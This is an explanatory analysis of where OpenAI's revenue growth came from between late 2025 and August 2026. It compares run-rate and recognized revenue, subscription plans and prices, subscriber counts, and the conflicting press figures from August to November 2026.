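# Where OpenAI's revenue growth came from between late 2025 and August 2026

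## What was reported in August 2026, and what OpenAI sells

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company whose best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT. It sells access to its AI models to individuals, companies and software developers, and since early 2026 it has also sold advertising. In August 2026 it was preparing to list its shares but was still private, so it did not have to publish quarterly accounts. Outsiders followed its sales through executives' remarks, leaked documents and press reports.

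Bloomberg reported on August 13, 2026, that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, roughly double its level at the end of 2025. It cited anonymous people familiar with the company's performance. *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), a summary by PYMNTS, attributes the faster growth partly to OpenAI's AI coding software, with further gains from subscription sales and a new advertising business. The core consumer business was also still growing. OpenAI declined to comment.

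A second summary, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Projects $40 Billion in Annualized Revenue as IPO Nears, Accelerating Growth*, puts more weight on coding, with subscriptions and advertising as additional contributors. Bloomberg's sources apparently said coding had a significant effect. Neither outlet gave a dollar amount for any of the causes.

Other outlets repeated the story within a day, some a little more cautiously. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) describes the company as not quite at $40 billion. All of this coverage relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so it amounts to one piece of evidence. Bloomberg had firmer evidence for the most recent month, an internal message in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that annualized revenue rose more than 20% in July.

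Later reports fit the August figure. OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That is a rate of $40 billion a year. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that annualized revenue was nearing $50 billion by September.

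### What OpenAI sells and how customers pay

Individuals can use ChatGPT on a free plan with limited use, or pay monthly for higher limits and stronger models. CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* (2026), a price-comparison page, listed the consumer prices in October 2026 as $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus, and $100, $200 or $500 for three versions of Pro. The $500 version probably came after the August report, since CostBench lists it as the only Pro plan with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was presenting as new in September. Plus and Pro subscribers who use up their allowance can buy credits for extra usage.

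Companies buy ChatGPT by the seat, with one seat for each employee on the plan. CostBench listed a standard Business seat at $25 a month and a Premium seat at $125, or $20 and $100 with annual billing. Larger organizations take the Enterprise plan, and OpenAI's sales staff quote them a price. Customers on both plans can also buy credits for many features, including Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, an agent that carries out multi-step office tasks. A company's bill can therefore rise a good deal without it adding any seats.

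Software developers mostly pay for the API rather than ChatGPT. The API lets their own programs call OpenAI's models. A shop might use it to run a customer-service assistant under its own name. OpenAI charges for each token the models read or write, rather than per seat. A token is a piece of text, often only part of a word.

Advertisers pay OpenAI to show ads to users who pay little or nothing. OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* that it would test ads in the United States on the free plan and on Go, and would keep Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise ad-free. The tests had only recently begun on February 20, when Ghaffary (2026) wrote about them in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. The end-of-2025 revenue figure therefore includes essentially no advertising, so any ad revenue OpenAI was earning by August counts entirely as growth.

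### Run rate and recognized revenue

The $40 billion is a run rate, also called annualized revenue. A company calculates it by scaling its revenue over a short recent period, often a month, up to a full year. Recognized revenue is the amount the company records in its accounts as sales for a completed period, such as a quarter or a year.

Recognized revenue and run rate can differ widely for a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a software firm sells $1 million worth of subscriptions in January, $2 million in February, and so on up to $12 million in December. Its recognized revenue for the year is the sum of the twelve months, $78 million. Its run rate in December is twelve times that month's sales, $144 million. Both figures are correct, but the firm has not sold $144 million worth of subscriptions that year, and will do so over the next year only if sales hold at the December level.

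How well one month's revenue predicts the next depends on the product. Subscriptions tend to renew, so their monthly revenue is a fairly good guide. Revenue from API calls, credits and ads varies with use and season. For example, annualized ad revenue later rose from $2 billion before the 2026 holidays to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Nobody could know in early December how much of that increase would last.

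No accounting standard specifies how a company must calculate its run rate. PYMNTS compared OpenAI's $40 billion with the $47 billion that its rival Anthropic had announced in May, and repeated Bloomberg's caution that the two companies may not calculate the figure the same way.

A third term, annual recurring revenue (ARR), strictly means the yearly value of continuing customer spending. Reporters covering OpenAI use it to mean the run rate, as does the company's finance chief.

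### Revenue by customer and revenue by product

OpenAI's revenue is commonly split by customer, into consumers and businesses (which OpenAI calls "enterprise"), or by product, into subscriptions, API use and advertising.

OpenAI mostly reports its public numbers by type of customer, consumer or enterprise. When it announced a $122 billion funding round on March 31, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave the enterprise share of revenue and said it was on course to equal the consumer share by the end of the year. It listed ChatGPT's subscribers and the advertising pilot under consumer, and API traffic and Codex's user numbers under enterprise, but did not define either term. A week later its chief revenue officer, Dresser (2026), used the same split in *The next phase of enterprise AI* and again cited Codex and the API as signs of enterprise momentum. OpenAI did not say in either text that enterprise revenue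 includes all API sales and all of Codex, though a reader could reasonably conclude that it does. For Codex this can hardly be true, because individuals use it on their personal plans.

The causes of growth in Bloomberg's report overlap, because coding software is a product, subscriptions are a way of charging, and the consumer business is a group of customers. If a programmer moves from Plus at $20 a month to Pro at $100 to use Codex more, OpenAI's run rate rises by $960. That $960 is growth in coding software, subscriptions and the consumer business, so adding up Bloomberg's causes would count it three times.

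Codex is the hardest product to classify. It reads, edits and tests software on a programmer's behalf, and OpenAI includes it in every ChatGPT plan from Free to Enterprise, with limits that vary by plan. In April 2026 OpenAI added another way to buy it. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI brings usage-based pricing for Codex in ChatGPT Business and Enterprise plans* (2026) reports that a company can give an employee a Codex-only seat with no fixed fee and pay for the tokens the employee uses. The table classifies the main ways OpenAI sells its products. OpenAI has published no such classification, so the last two columns are inferences from how it charges.

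| Who is using Codex | What brings in the money | By customer | By product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person on the free plan | Ads in ChatGPT, if any | Consumer | Advertising |
| A person on Plus or Pro | The monthly fee | Consumer | Subscription |
| The same person, past the plan's allowance | Credits | Consumer | Unclear: usage on top of a subscription |
| An employee with an ordinary company seat | The fee per seat | Enterprise | Subscription |
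| An employee with a Codex-only seat | Tokens used | Enterprise | Unclear: part of a ChatGPT plan, with API-style pricing |

Even the consumer and enterprise categories, which look settled, are not sharply divided. A freelance programmer who pays for Pro out of business income presumably counts as a consumer, while two partners with a pair of Business seats count as an enterprise. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, expects more of this. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) described a "continuous blurring" between the two segments as people use the company's agents both at home and at work.

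### The level at the end of 2025

The best starting point on record for measuring "double" comes from Friar. On January 18, 2026, Friar (2026) argued in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI's revenue had grown in step with its computing power, citing three yearly figures: "$2B ARR in 2023, $6B in 2024, and $20B+ in 2025." Ghaffary reported the last two as annualized revenue, and they have to be read that way because the accounts for those years show much lower sales. Friar did not say which month the 2025 figure was for or how OpenAI had calculated it.

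The Information reported a more exact figure of $21.4 billion at the end of the year, citing two people with knowledge of the figures. That is consistent with "$20B+" and comes to about $1.8 billion a month. RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* gave a roughly similar figure of nearly $2 billion a month by the end of 2025.

Recognized revenue for all of 2025 was far lower, at $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. The blogger Ed Zitron published these figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using audited financial documents that the Financial Times independently verified. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, preferred to reserve judgment on leaked numbers until OpenAI files its own. But audited accounts that two separate outlets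 have examined are better evidence than most of what is available on OpenAI's finances.

As with the invented software firm, growth during the year explains most of the gap between OpenAI's recognized revenue of $13 billion for 2025 and its annualized revenue of $21 billion at the end of the year. OpenAI brought in about $1.1 billion in an average month of 2025 and about $1.8 billion in December, based on The Information's figure. For 2024, recognized revenue was $3.7 billion and year-end annualized revenue was $6 billion. The annualized figure was about 1.6 times recognized revenue in both years, as one would expect if the company grew at a similar pace in each.

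The two measures may also differ in what they cover. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, says that OpenAI's annualized figures exclude licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals. Zitron's documents show that in 2025 Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, paid it $867 million. Zitron does not say how much of that money OpenAI booked as revenue. If OpenAI booked all of it, it would be about 9% of the year's revenue, and the annualized figures might exclude some of it.

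Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's annualized run rate had roughly doubled, to $40 billion, by August 2026. That is twice Friar's rounded figure for late 2025 and about 1.9 times The Information's figure of $21.4 billion. The run rate therefore grew by about $19 billion to $20 billion, or somewhat more if it was already well past $40 billion when Bloomberg's sources spoke. OpenAI has not published a figure for the increase. Comparing the $40 billion with the $13 billion in revenue for 2025 would wrongly suggest that revenue tripled in under eight months, because the first figure is a run rate and the second is a full year's revenue.

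## How the run rate is calculated, and when it doubled

OpenAI does not explain how it calculates its run rate. The company declined to comment when Fortune asked in December 2026, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Companies can annualize revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, Forlini writes.

Landymore (2026) gives a more specific account of OpenAI's method in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, an article on the technology site Futurism. In this account, the run rate has two parts. One is the money OpenAI earns from active subscriptions over a period such as a month or a quarter, and the other is a projection, based on recent usage data, of how much customers will use its products over a year. Presumably OpenAI also scales the subscription money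 up to a full year, since otherwise the two parts would cover different lengths of time.

Landymore gives no source for the method, though much of the article retells a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI has not confirmed the method. "Recent" could mean the last week or the last three months. It is also unclear how OpenAI annualizes advertising revenue, which comes from neither subscriptions nor other payments by ChatGPT's users.

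### Why the run rate moves before quarterly sales do

Suppose someone starts a $20-a-month Plus subscription on September 30. If OpenAI counts the subscriptions active that day, the run rate rises by $240. Recognized revenue for the third quarter rises by one day's worth of the fee, about 67 cents.

Usage can move the run rate further, because it can change a lot without anyone joining or leaving. For example, an invented company earns $100 million a month from subscriptions all year. It also earns $50 million a month from usage, except from June through November, when it earns $100 million a month from usage. The company calculates its run rate by multiplying revenue from the last month of each quarter by twelve.

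| Quarter | Sales in the quarter | Change | Run rate at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $450 million | | $1.8 billion | |
| April to June | $500 million | +11% | $2.4 billion | +33% |
| July to September | $600 million | +20% | $2.4 billion | none |
| October to December | $550 million | −8% | $1.8 billion | −25% |

The run rate reflects all of June's jump immediately. Quarterly sales don't fully reflect it until September, so they show 20% growth in a quarter when the company was not growing. In December the run rate falls three times as far as quarterly sales. A run rate based on the latest week would swing even more, because one busy week would be projected over a whole year.

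OpenAI charges by usage for much of what it sells, through the API, credits and Codex-only seats. The more of its revenue comes from these, the more its run rate will behave like the invented company's.

### The figures from December to August

The Information reported in March that OpenAI's run rate had passed $25 billion. *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度* (赵), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites that report and says OpenAI was quoting the same level in April. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026), relying on the Wall Street Journal, later reported that OpenAI had told investors its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, a rise of 18%.

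Growth then picked up. The internal memo that Bloomberg obtained put July's growth at more than 20%, and 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026) makes clear that this was growth over June. OpenAI also told investors privately that growth had accelerated since it launched new models in July, but Wheatley notes that it gave them no numbers. Friar gave a figure around August 20, when she put growth for the quarter to date at 35%.

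The $40 billion figure has slightly better support than Bloomberg's anonymous sources alone. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* attributes it to a message Brockman shared inside OpenAI in mid-August.

The third column of the table converts monthly and quarterly sales to a yearly pace by multiplication. The other figures are as reported.

| Date | Reported figure | Yearly pace | Origin |
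|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Run rate of more than $20 billion, or $21.4 billion | Same | Friar; The Information |
| End of February 2026 | Run rate of about $25 billion | Same | The Information, cited by 赵 |
| March | Revenue of $2 billion a month | $24 billion | OpenAI's funding announcement |
| First quarter | Recognized revenue of $5.7 billion | $22.8 billion | Wall Street Journal, cited by Wheatley |
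| Second quarter | Recognized revenue of $6.7 billion | $26.8 billion | Wall Street Journal, cited by Wheatley |
| July | Run rate up more than 20% in the month | No level given | Internal memo, cited by 智东西 |
| Mid-August | Run rate above $40 billion | Same | Bloomberg, cited by PYMNTS |
| About August 20 | Run rate up 35% since the end of June | No level given | Friar |

The early figures agree quite well. First-quarter sales annualize to $22.8 billion, which is between the $21.4 billion run rate at the end of December and the $24 billion to $25 billion of February and March. If the run rates had been well above OpenAI's actual sales, there would be a gap between the two. The small drop from $25 billion in February to $24 billion in March is probably rounding, because "$2 billion a month" could mean anything from about $1.95 billion to $2.05 billion. Another possible explanation is that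 a projection from the latest usage runs slightly ahead of the month's sales.

The two growth rates for the summer are also consistent. A run rate that grows 20% in July and continues growing at that pace until August 20 ends up 35% above its level at the end of June, which is the figure Friar gave.

### Where the run rate stood at the end of June

None of these reports gives the run rate at the end of June, so they don't show how much of the doubling happened before the summer. There are two ways to work out that run rate, and they use different dates for the $40 billion.

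If the run rate was $40 billion in mid-August, and Friar's 35% describes the same increase, then the run rate at the end of June was $40 billion divided by 1.35, or $29.6 billion. This estimate could be off by about $1 billion, because the mid-August figure and Friar's statement are about a week apart. If the run rate had reached $41 billion by the time Friar spoke, the end-of-June figure would be $30.4 billion.

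Alternatively, the run rate may already have been $40 billion at the end of July. Bloomberg's memo dealt with July's results, and Brockman, writing in August, could have been giving staff the month's closing figure. In that case, the run rate at the end of June was at most $33.3 billion ($40 billion divided by 1.2), because growth in July was more than 20%.

The next table shows what each level would imply. Its second-quarter sales figures are based on the assumption that the run rate rose evenly from $24 billion or $25 billion at the end of March.

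| | June at $29.6 billion | June at $33.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate added after June | $10.4 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Share of the increase, starting from $20 billion | 52% | 33% |
| Share of the increase, starting from $21.4 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Implied second-quarter sales | $6.7 billion to $6.8 billion | $7.2 billion to $7.3 billion |

Between a third and slightly over half of the increase came after the end of June, in at most six or seven weeks, and the rest came over the six months before that.

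Second-quarter sales fit the lower June figure better. OpenAI recognized $6.7 billion, almost exactly what a steady climb to a run rate of $29.6 billion would produce. A steady climb to $33.3 billion would have produced about half a billion dollars more. The higher figure is still possible because the quarter's sales, which annualize to $26.8 billion, reflect an average that could be well below the rate in the last few days of June. If most of the growth came right at the end, the run rate could have reached $33 billion without adding much to the quarter's sales.

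Revenue from Microsoft complicates both estimates. The August figure included money that OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Dina reports, citing The Information. OpenAI stopped receiving that money around April, so it is odd that a measure of current pace still included it four months later. OpenAI may have left it in to make the figure comparable with earlier ones, but that is a guess. Second-quarter sales would have contained little of it, so part of the gap between those sales and a June run rate of $33 billion could be Azure revenue counted only in the run rate.

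The date of the doubling depends on the starting point. From Friar's rounded $20 billion, the run rate doubled in mid-August or shortly before. From The Information's $21.4 billion, it had to reach $42.8 billion, which would have taken another week or two at July's pace. If the Azure money was a large part of the August figure, what OpenAI was actually taking in doubled later still, though very probably before the end of September, when the run rate was close to $50 billion.

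### Friar's remark about July

On July 29, two weeks before Bloomberg's report, Friar told an all-staff meeting that July's annual recurring revenue had exceeded that of the whole second quarter, which she said had also been good. Her remarks come from a partial transcript of the meeting that CNBC obtained.

Friar's comparison makes sense if it refers to added run rate, meaning that OpenAI's run rate rose by more in July alone than in April, May and June together. July's sales cannot have been larger than the second quarter's $6.7 billion, since that would be a pace of $80 billion a year. If Friar meant only that the run rate was higher in July than at any time in the second quarter, that would be true of any company that was still growing and would hardly have been worth announcing.

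On this reading, the remark also helps to settle the June level. If June ended at $29.6 billion, the run rate had risen by about $5 billion in the second quarter, from $24 billion or $25 billion. Growth of 20% in July would then have added $5.9 billion, more than in the second quarter, as Friar said. If June ended at $33.3 billion, the second quarter had added more than $8 billion and July only $6.7 billion, and Friar would have been wrong. A higher June level would fit her remark if July's growth was well above 20%. With growth of 25%, for example, June would have ended at $32 billion, and July would have added $8 billion, against about $7 billion in the second quarter. "More than 20%" could mean 25%, but it would be a modest way to describe it.

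The same remark led to a much higher estimate in the press. 赵 cites an unattributed calculation in which the run rate rose from $25 billion to $42 billion during the second quarter. By that reasoning, July must have added more than the quarter's $17 billion, which would put the run rate close to $60 billion by the end of the month.

The reasoning is fine and reads Friar's words sensibly, but the $42 billion figure is too high. If the run rate had climbed evenly from $25 billion to $42 billion, OpenAI would have recognized about $8.4 billion in revenue over the quarter, but it recognized $6.7 billion. Two weeks after the run rate had supposedly reached $60 billion, Bloomberg's sources and Brockman's message both put it at about $40 billion. For the estimate to be right, the run rate would have had to fall by a third in the first half of August, while Friar was reporting 35% growth for the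 quarter.

### $70 billion or $50 billion in September

Published figures conflicted more sharply in the autumn. On September 29, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article citing sources familiar with OpenAI's finances, reported that the run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times put it at nearly $50 billion. Reuters confirmed the lower figure the same day through its own source, in a story KSL carried as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

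The growth rate and run rate in the Axios article are inconsistent. If $70 billion was 70% more than at the end of June, the run rate at the end of June was about $41 billion. That is above the figure Bloomberg reported for mid-August, and far above what second-quarter sales can support. Growth of 70% from $29.6 billion gives $50.3 billion, so the 70% was evidently right but corresponds to this lower run rate, not to $70 billion.

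It is also further evidence against a June level of $33.3 billion, which would have grown to almost $57 billion. The Azure money could explain the gap if it was worth around $4 billion a year and OpenAI left it out of the September figure. Otherwise, June was near $30 billion, and somewhat more than half of the increase up to August came in July and the first half of August.

The $10 billion in third-quarter sales that The Information reported also fits a run rate that rose from $29.6 billion to $50 billion. An even climb between those figures would bring in $9.95 billion over three months, whereas one from $41 billion to $70 billion would bring in nearly $14 billion. The quarter was OpenAI's first with $10 billion in sales, almost three times the total a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

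Friar has since given the lower figure on the record. In a November 10 interview, she put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and the run rate at about $50 billion, according to 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

Axios corrected its own story on the day of the Financial Times report. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the $70 billion figure to a difference in definition. Anthropic counts the full price of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales of that kind. Investors wanted a number comparable to Anthropic's, so someone "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method.

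Dina relays a different explanation from The Information, which attributed the $70 billion to one unnamed investor's estimate, made after Friar had spoken of 70% growth over the third quarter. This suggests that the investor mistakenly added 70% to the latest public figure, the $40 billion from August, which gives $68 billion, or "almost $70 billion". That would count the growth of July and early August twice. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and a grossed-up figure could also have grown 70%, from about $41 billion in June. But grossing up requires an estimate of about $20 billion a year in extra cloud sales, while investors already had both numbers needed to make the mistake.

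It is also unclear how far OpenAI was responsible for the $70 billion figure. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors at a separate event. A source who knew the documents told CNN that the figure had not come from OpenAI, and the Financial Times traced it to "attempts by OpenAI's own investors" to compare the two companies. According to The Information, OpenAI did not dispute the figure in the nine days before the correction.

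Whichever explanation is right, the $70 billion figure is not comparable with the $20 billion of late 2025 or the $40 billion of August. On October 9, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had also forecast a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year. OpenAI had shared that forecast, which started from the lower September figure, with investors during talks on a funding round.

### The plateau in October and November

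Growth of 70% in a quarter is about 19% a month, so OpenAI roughly kept up July's pace through September. But the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, Forlini reports, citing anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal. One of those sources said this was about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations.

If the shortfall refers to the end of November, OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion by then. That matches the forecast it gave investors in October, since a steady climb from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would reach about $63 billion at the end of November. To meet the forecast from its actual level, OpenAI would have to grow 40% in December.

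The run rate may not have been exactly flat. It was reported as "nearly" $50 billion in September and "roughly" $50 billion in November, so it could have risen or fallen by a few percent. The reports give no figure for October, so it may also have risen that month and fallen back in November. Even with a flat run rate, sales will probably show healthy growth in the fourth quarter. Three months at a steady $50 billion a year bring in $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. The invented company's sales also kept rising for a quarter after its run rate stopped growing.

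The Journal's sources blamed GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, for much of the slowdown. Several early testers disliked it, and one quoted by Forlini recommended an Anthropic model for coding instead. Neither individuals nor companies raised their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the Journal's report.

The dates make this a weak explanation for the whole two months. Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* reports that OpenAI released the new models on November 17, so a poor reception could have affected only the last two weeks of November. It may explain why revenue did not recover late in the month, but it cannot explain October unless customers were already holding back before the release.

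Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote on November 25 that the company had also mistakenly discounted usage of Astra and Sol, two versions of GPT-6.2, for most users since the launch. Once OpenAI had fixed this, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol. While the discount lasted, they could do more within their plans and had less reason to buy credits or upgrade. The effect on the run rate depends on which days OpenAI projects from. A projection from all of November would include about eight days of unusually low credit sales, while one from the last few days would include none.

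Forlini also cites competition, particularly for business customers, among whom Anthropic is strong. Google's Neon model, released in late November, and Amazon's Ergo, released in December, were also well received, but they came too late to account for much of the plateau. OpenAI did not address the run rate directly in its reply to Fortune. It pointed to fast growth in advertising, to its cybersecurity products, and to an enterprise run rate that had doubled in the third quarter, before the plateau began.

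## Consumer ChatGPT: subscriptions and advertising

*OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, estimates that consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026. Nearly all of that consumer revenue came from people paying for ChatGPT, since OpenAI only started showing ads in February.

A month's subscription revenue is the number of subscribers multiplied by the average price they pay. If a service has 50 million subscribers and loses 4% of them every month, it needs 2 million new ones a month to stay the same size. The average price can fall even if no plan gets cheaper, because most new subscribers may pick the cheapest plan or existing ones may move down to it.

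### Plans and prices from January to August 2026

OpenAI changed the plans priced above and below Plus. Plus itself has cost $20 a month since February 2023, 张 notes, so OpenAI's growth in 2026 did not come from charging Plus subscribers more.

OpenAI launched Go, the cheaper plan, in India in August 2025. It cost ₹399 a month at launch, a little under $5, according to OpenAI release notes cited in Willison's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI then took Go to 170 more countries, and on January 16, 2026, it began selling the plan everywhere ChatGPT is available, including the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), Go subscribers got ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as free users, but the messages were with GPT-5.2 Instant, a model for quick answers. People who wanted Codex or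 GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, had a reason to pay for Plus. Pro added the strongest model, GPT-5.2 Pro.

Pro cost $200 in January. By August 20, 张 listed its price as $100 to $200, so OpenAI must have added the $100 version in between. The $500 version came too late to affect the August run rate. Forlini (2026) reported it on September 29 from OpenAI's annual developer event, in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*.

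| Plan | US price per month | When it was on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Go | $8 | From January 16, 2026 (in India from August 2025, at a lower price) |
| Plus | $20 | Throughout, at the same price since February 2023 |
| Pro, cheaper version | $100 | From a date between January 16 and August 20, 2026 |
| Pro | $200 | Throughout |
| Pro, dearest version | $500 | From September 29, 2026, after the period |

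### How Go affects the average price

Go adds revenue from people who would not pay $20 a month for Plus, but it also gives Plus subscribers a cheaper plan to switch to. An American who switches still counts as one subscriber but pays $12 a month less. OpenAI needs one and a half new Go subscribers at $8 to make up for that. Where Go costs $5 and Plus costs about the same as in the US, it needs three.

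At the start of 2026, OpenAI forecast that Go would grow about 36-fold during the year, to 112 million subscribers, while Plus would shrink by 80%, to about 9 million, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. It expected tens of millions of people to downgrade from Plus to Go, and the number of Pro subscribers to double but remain under 1% of the total. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI forecasts 80% drop in ChatGPT Plus as cheaper tier takes over* (2026) gives the starting numbers as 44 million Plus subscribers and 3 million Go subscribers in 2025. Go's share of paying subscribers would rise from 7% to 92%, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026).

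The forecast implies little growth in subscription revenue, and possibly a decline. The number of Plus and Go subscribers rises more than two and a half times, but their average monthly price drops from about $19 to between $6 and $9. At $20 for Plus and $5 for Go, the 2025 subscribers would pay about $895 million a month, and those at the end of 2026 would pay $740 million, or 17% less. If every Go subscriber paid the American price of $8, the total would rise 19%, from $904 million to $1,076 million.

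OpenAI hoped that showing ads to a larger number of people would bring in more than Plus had, The Information reported. Ads were to bring in 36% of OpenAI's revenue by 2030, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go*.

By August, the shift to Go seems to have been much smaller than OpenAI had forecast. 张 wrote on August 20 that Plus was still by far the most important plan, but gave no numbers. The subscriber counts and revenue figures also suggest a smaller shift.

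### How many people subscribe

OpenAI has given only a few subscriber counts, and they do not all cover the same plans.

| Date | Subscribers | Plans covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 35 million | Plus and Pro |
| 2025, probably at year-end | 44 million, plus 3 million | Plus, plus Go |
| February 27, 2026 | More than 50 million | Consumer plans |
| March 31, 2026 | More than 50 million | Consumer plans |
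| December 2, 2026 | More than 100 million | Consumer and business plans |

The July 2025 figure comes from Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reports more than 50 million consumer subscribers for February and, separately, more than 9 million paying business users.

The December figure of 100 million paying subscribers, which OpenAI announced at a press briefing, covers both individual and business subscriptions. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026), and *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (Kowalski, 2026) agree on this, but all three rely on Business Insider's report of the briefing. OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are business seats, or whether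 it counted education accounts.

February's two figures add up to at least 59 million paying users of all kinds, so the increase to 100 million by December was about 70%, not a doubling. It was a little less if the February totals were well above the stated minimums.

There seems to be no count of consumer subscribers from the summer, when the run rate passed $40 billion. In mid-August, Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* still used the 50 million figure from March. There would have been about 91 million consumer subscribers in December if the number of business users had not grown since February, or 73 million if it had tripled to 27 million. Assuming steady growth from 50 million in February, that gives a rough estimate of 64 million to 75 million for mid-August.

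This range could easily be too high, because ChatGPT gained users faster in the autumn than in the spring and summer, and new subscribers may have followed the same pattern. It also depends on a guess about business seats. But it probably rules out both 50 million and 90 million for August.

### Users, cancellations and upgrades

ChatGPT's user growth had slowed before the period began. iTiger's *OpenAI Projects 220M Paid ChatGPT Users by 2030* reported that weekly users grew 42% month over month in January 2025 but only 13% by September. It also reported that Friar had told investors stricter content moderation had slightly reduced use of ChatGPT. OpenAI hoped to regain some of that use by checking users' ages and giving adults more freedom.

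The slowdown is believable, but the monthly rates are probably wrong. ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in October to 900 million in February (ProPakistani, 2026), or about 3% a month. Growth of 13% a month would have taken it to about 1.3 billion. The rates may have covered periods longer than a month.

Growth stayed slow through the summer. On August 31, OpenAI put the number at more than 1 billion, perhaps 11% or 12% above February's. Growth then sped up. Adam Fry, ChatGPT's consumer product lead, said on November 2 that the number had reached 1.2 billion, up from 1 billion two months earlier, according to *OpenAI*, Sacra's profile of the company.

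The number of users rose by about an eighth while the run rate rose by 60%, from $25 billion to $40 billion. New users alone cannot explain much of the growth in consumer revenue. A larger share of users must have been paying, or the average payer must have been paying more, or both. About 5% of weekly users paid for Plus or Pro in July 2025. Consumer subscribers were 5.6% of weekly users in February 2026 and, on the estimate above, 6% to 7.5% in August.

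OpenAI said January and February 2026 were on track to be its biggest months ever for new subscribers, but it does not publish how many people cancel. If it was counting sign-ups before cancellations, the net gain could have been small. If it meant the net gain, each month would have beaten the average for July to the end of 2025, when subscribers rose from 35 million to about 47 million, or 2.4 million a month. That would have brought the total to at least 52 million by the end of February.

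The reports contain equally little information about upgrades. OpenAI forecast that Pro would double in 2026, and the $100 version made it much cheaper to move up from Plus. People might upgrade to use Codex more. Nobody has published a count of Pro subscribers since, and Faisal notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many people are on each plan.

A day after OpenAI announced 100 million paying users, Brockman told staff in an internal memo that user numbers would no longer be the company's most important measure before it goes public, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). He replaced them with "time-discounted revenue", which favors work that will raise sales soon.

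### The average subscriber in March seems to pay $24

OpenAI's March revenue figures provide a check on the subscriber count. The company said then that it was generating $2 billion a month and that enterprise made up more than 40% of revenue. That leaves at most $1.2 billion a month for consumers, or $24 for each of the 50 million subscribers.

This is more than Plus costs, but it should be less, because some of those subscribers were on Go, at $8 or about $5, and very few were on Pro. Either the number of subscribers or the revenue per subscriber was higher than the published figures suggest.

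The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had well over 50 million subscribers when it reported "more than 50 million". At exactly $20 each, it would take 60 million subscribers to pay $1.2 billion. OpenAI would probably have announced 60 million if it had reached that number, but about 55 million would fit its wording, especially after two record months.

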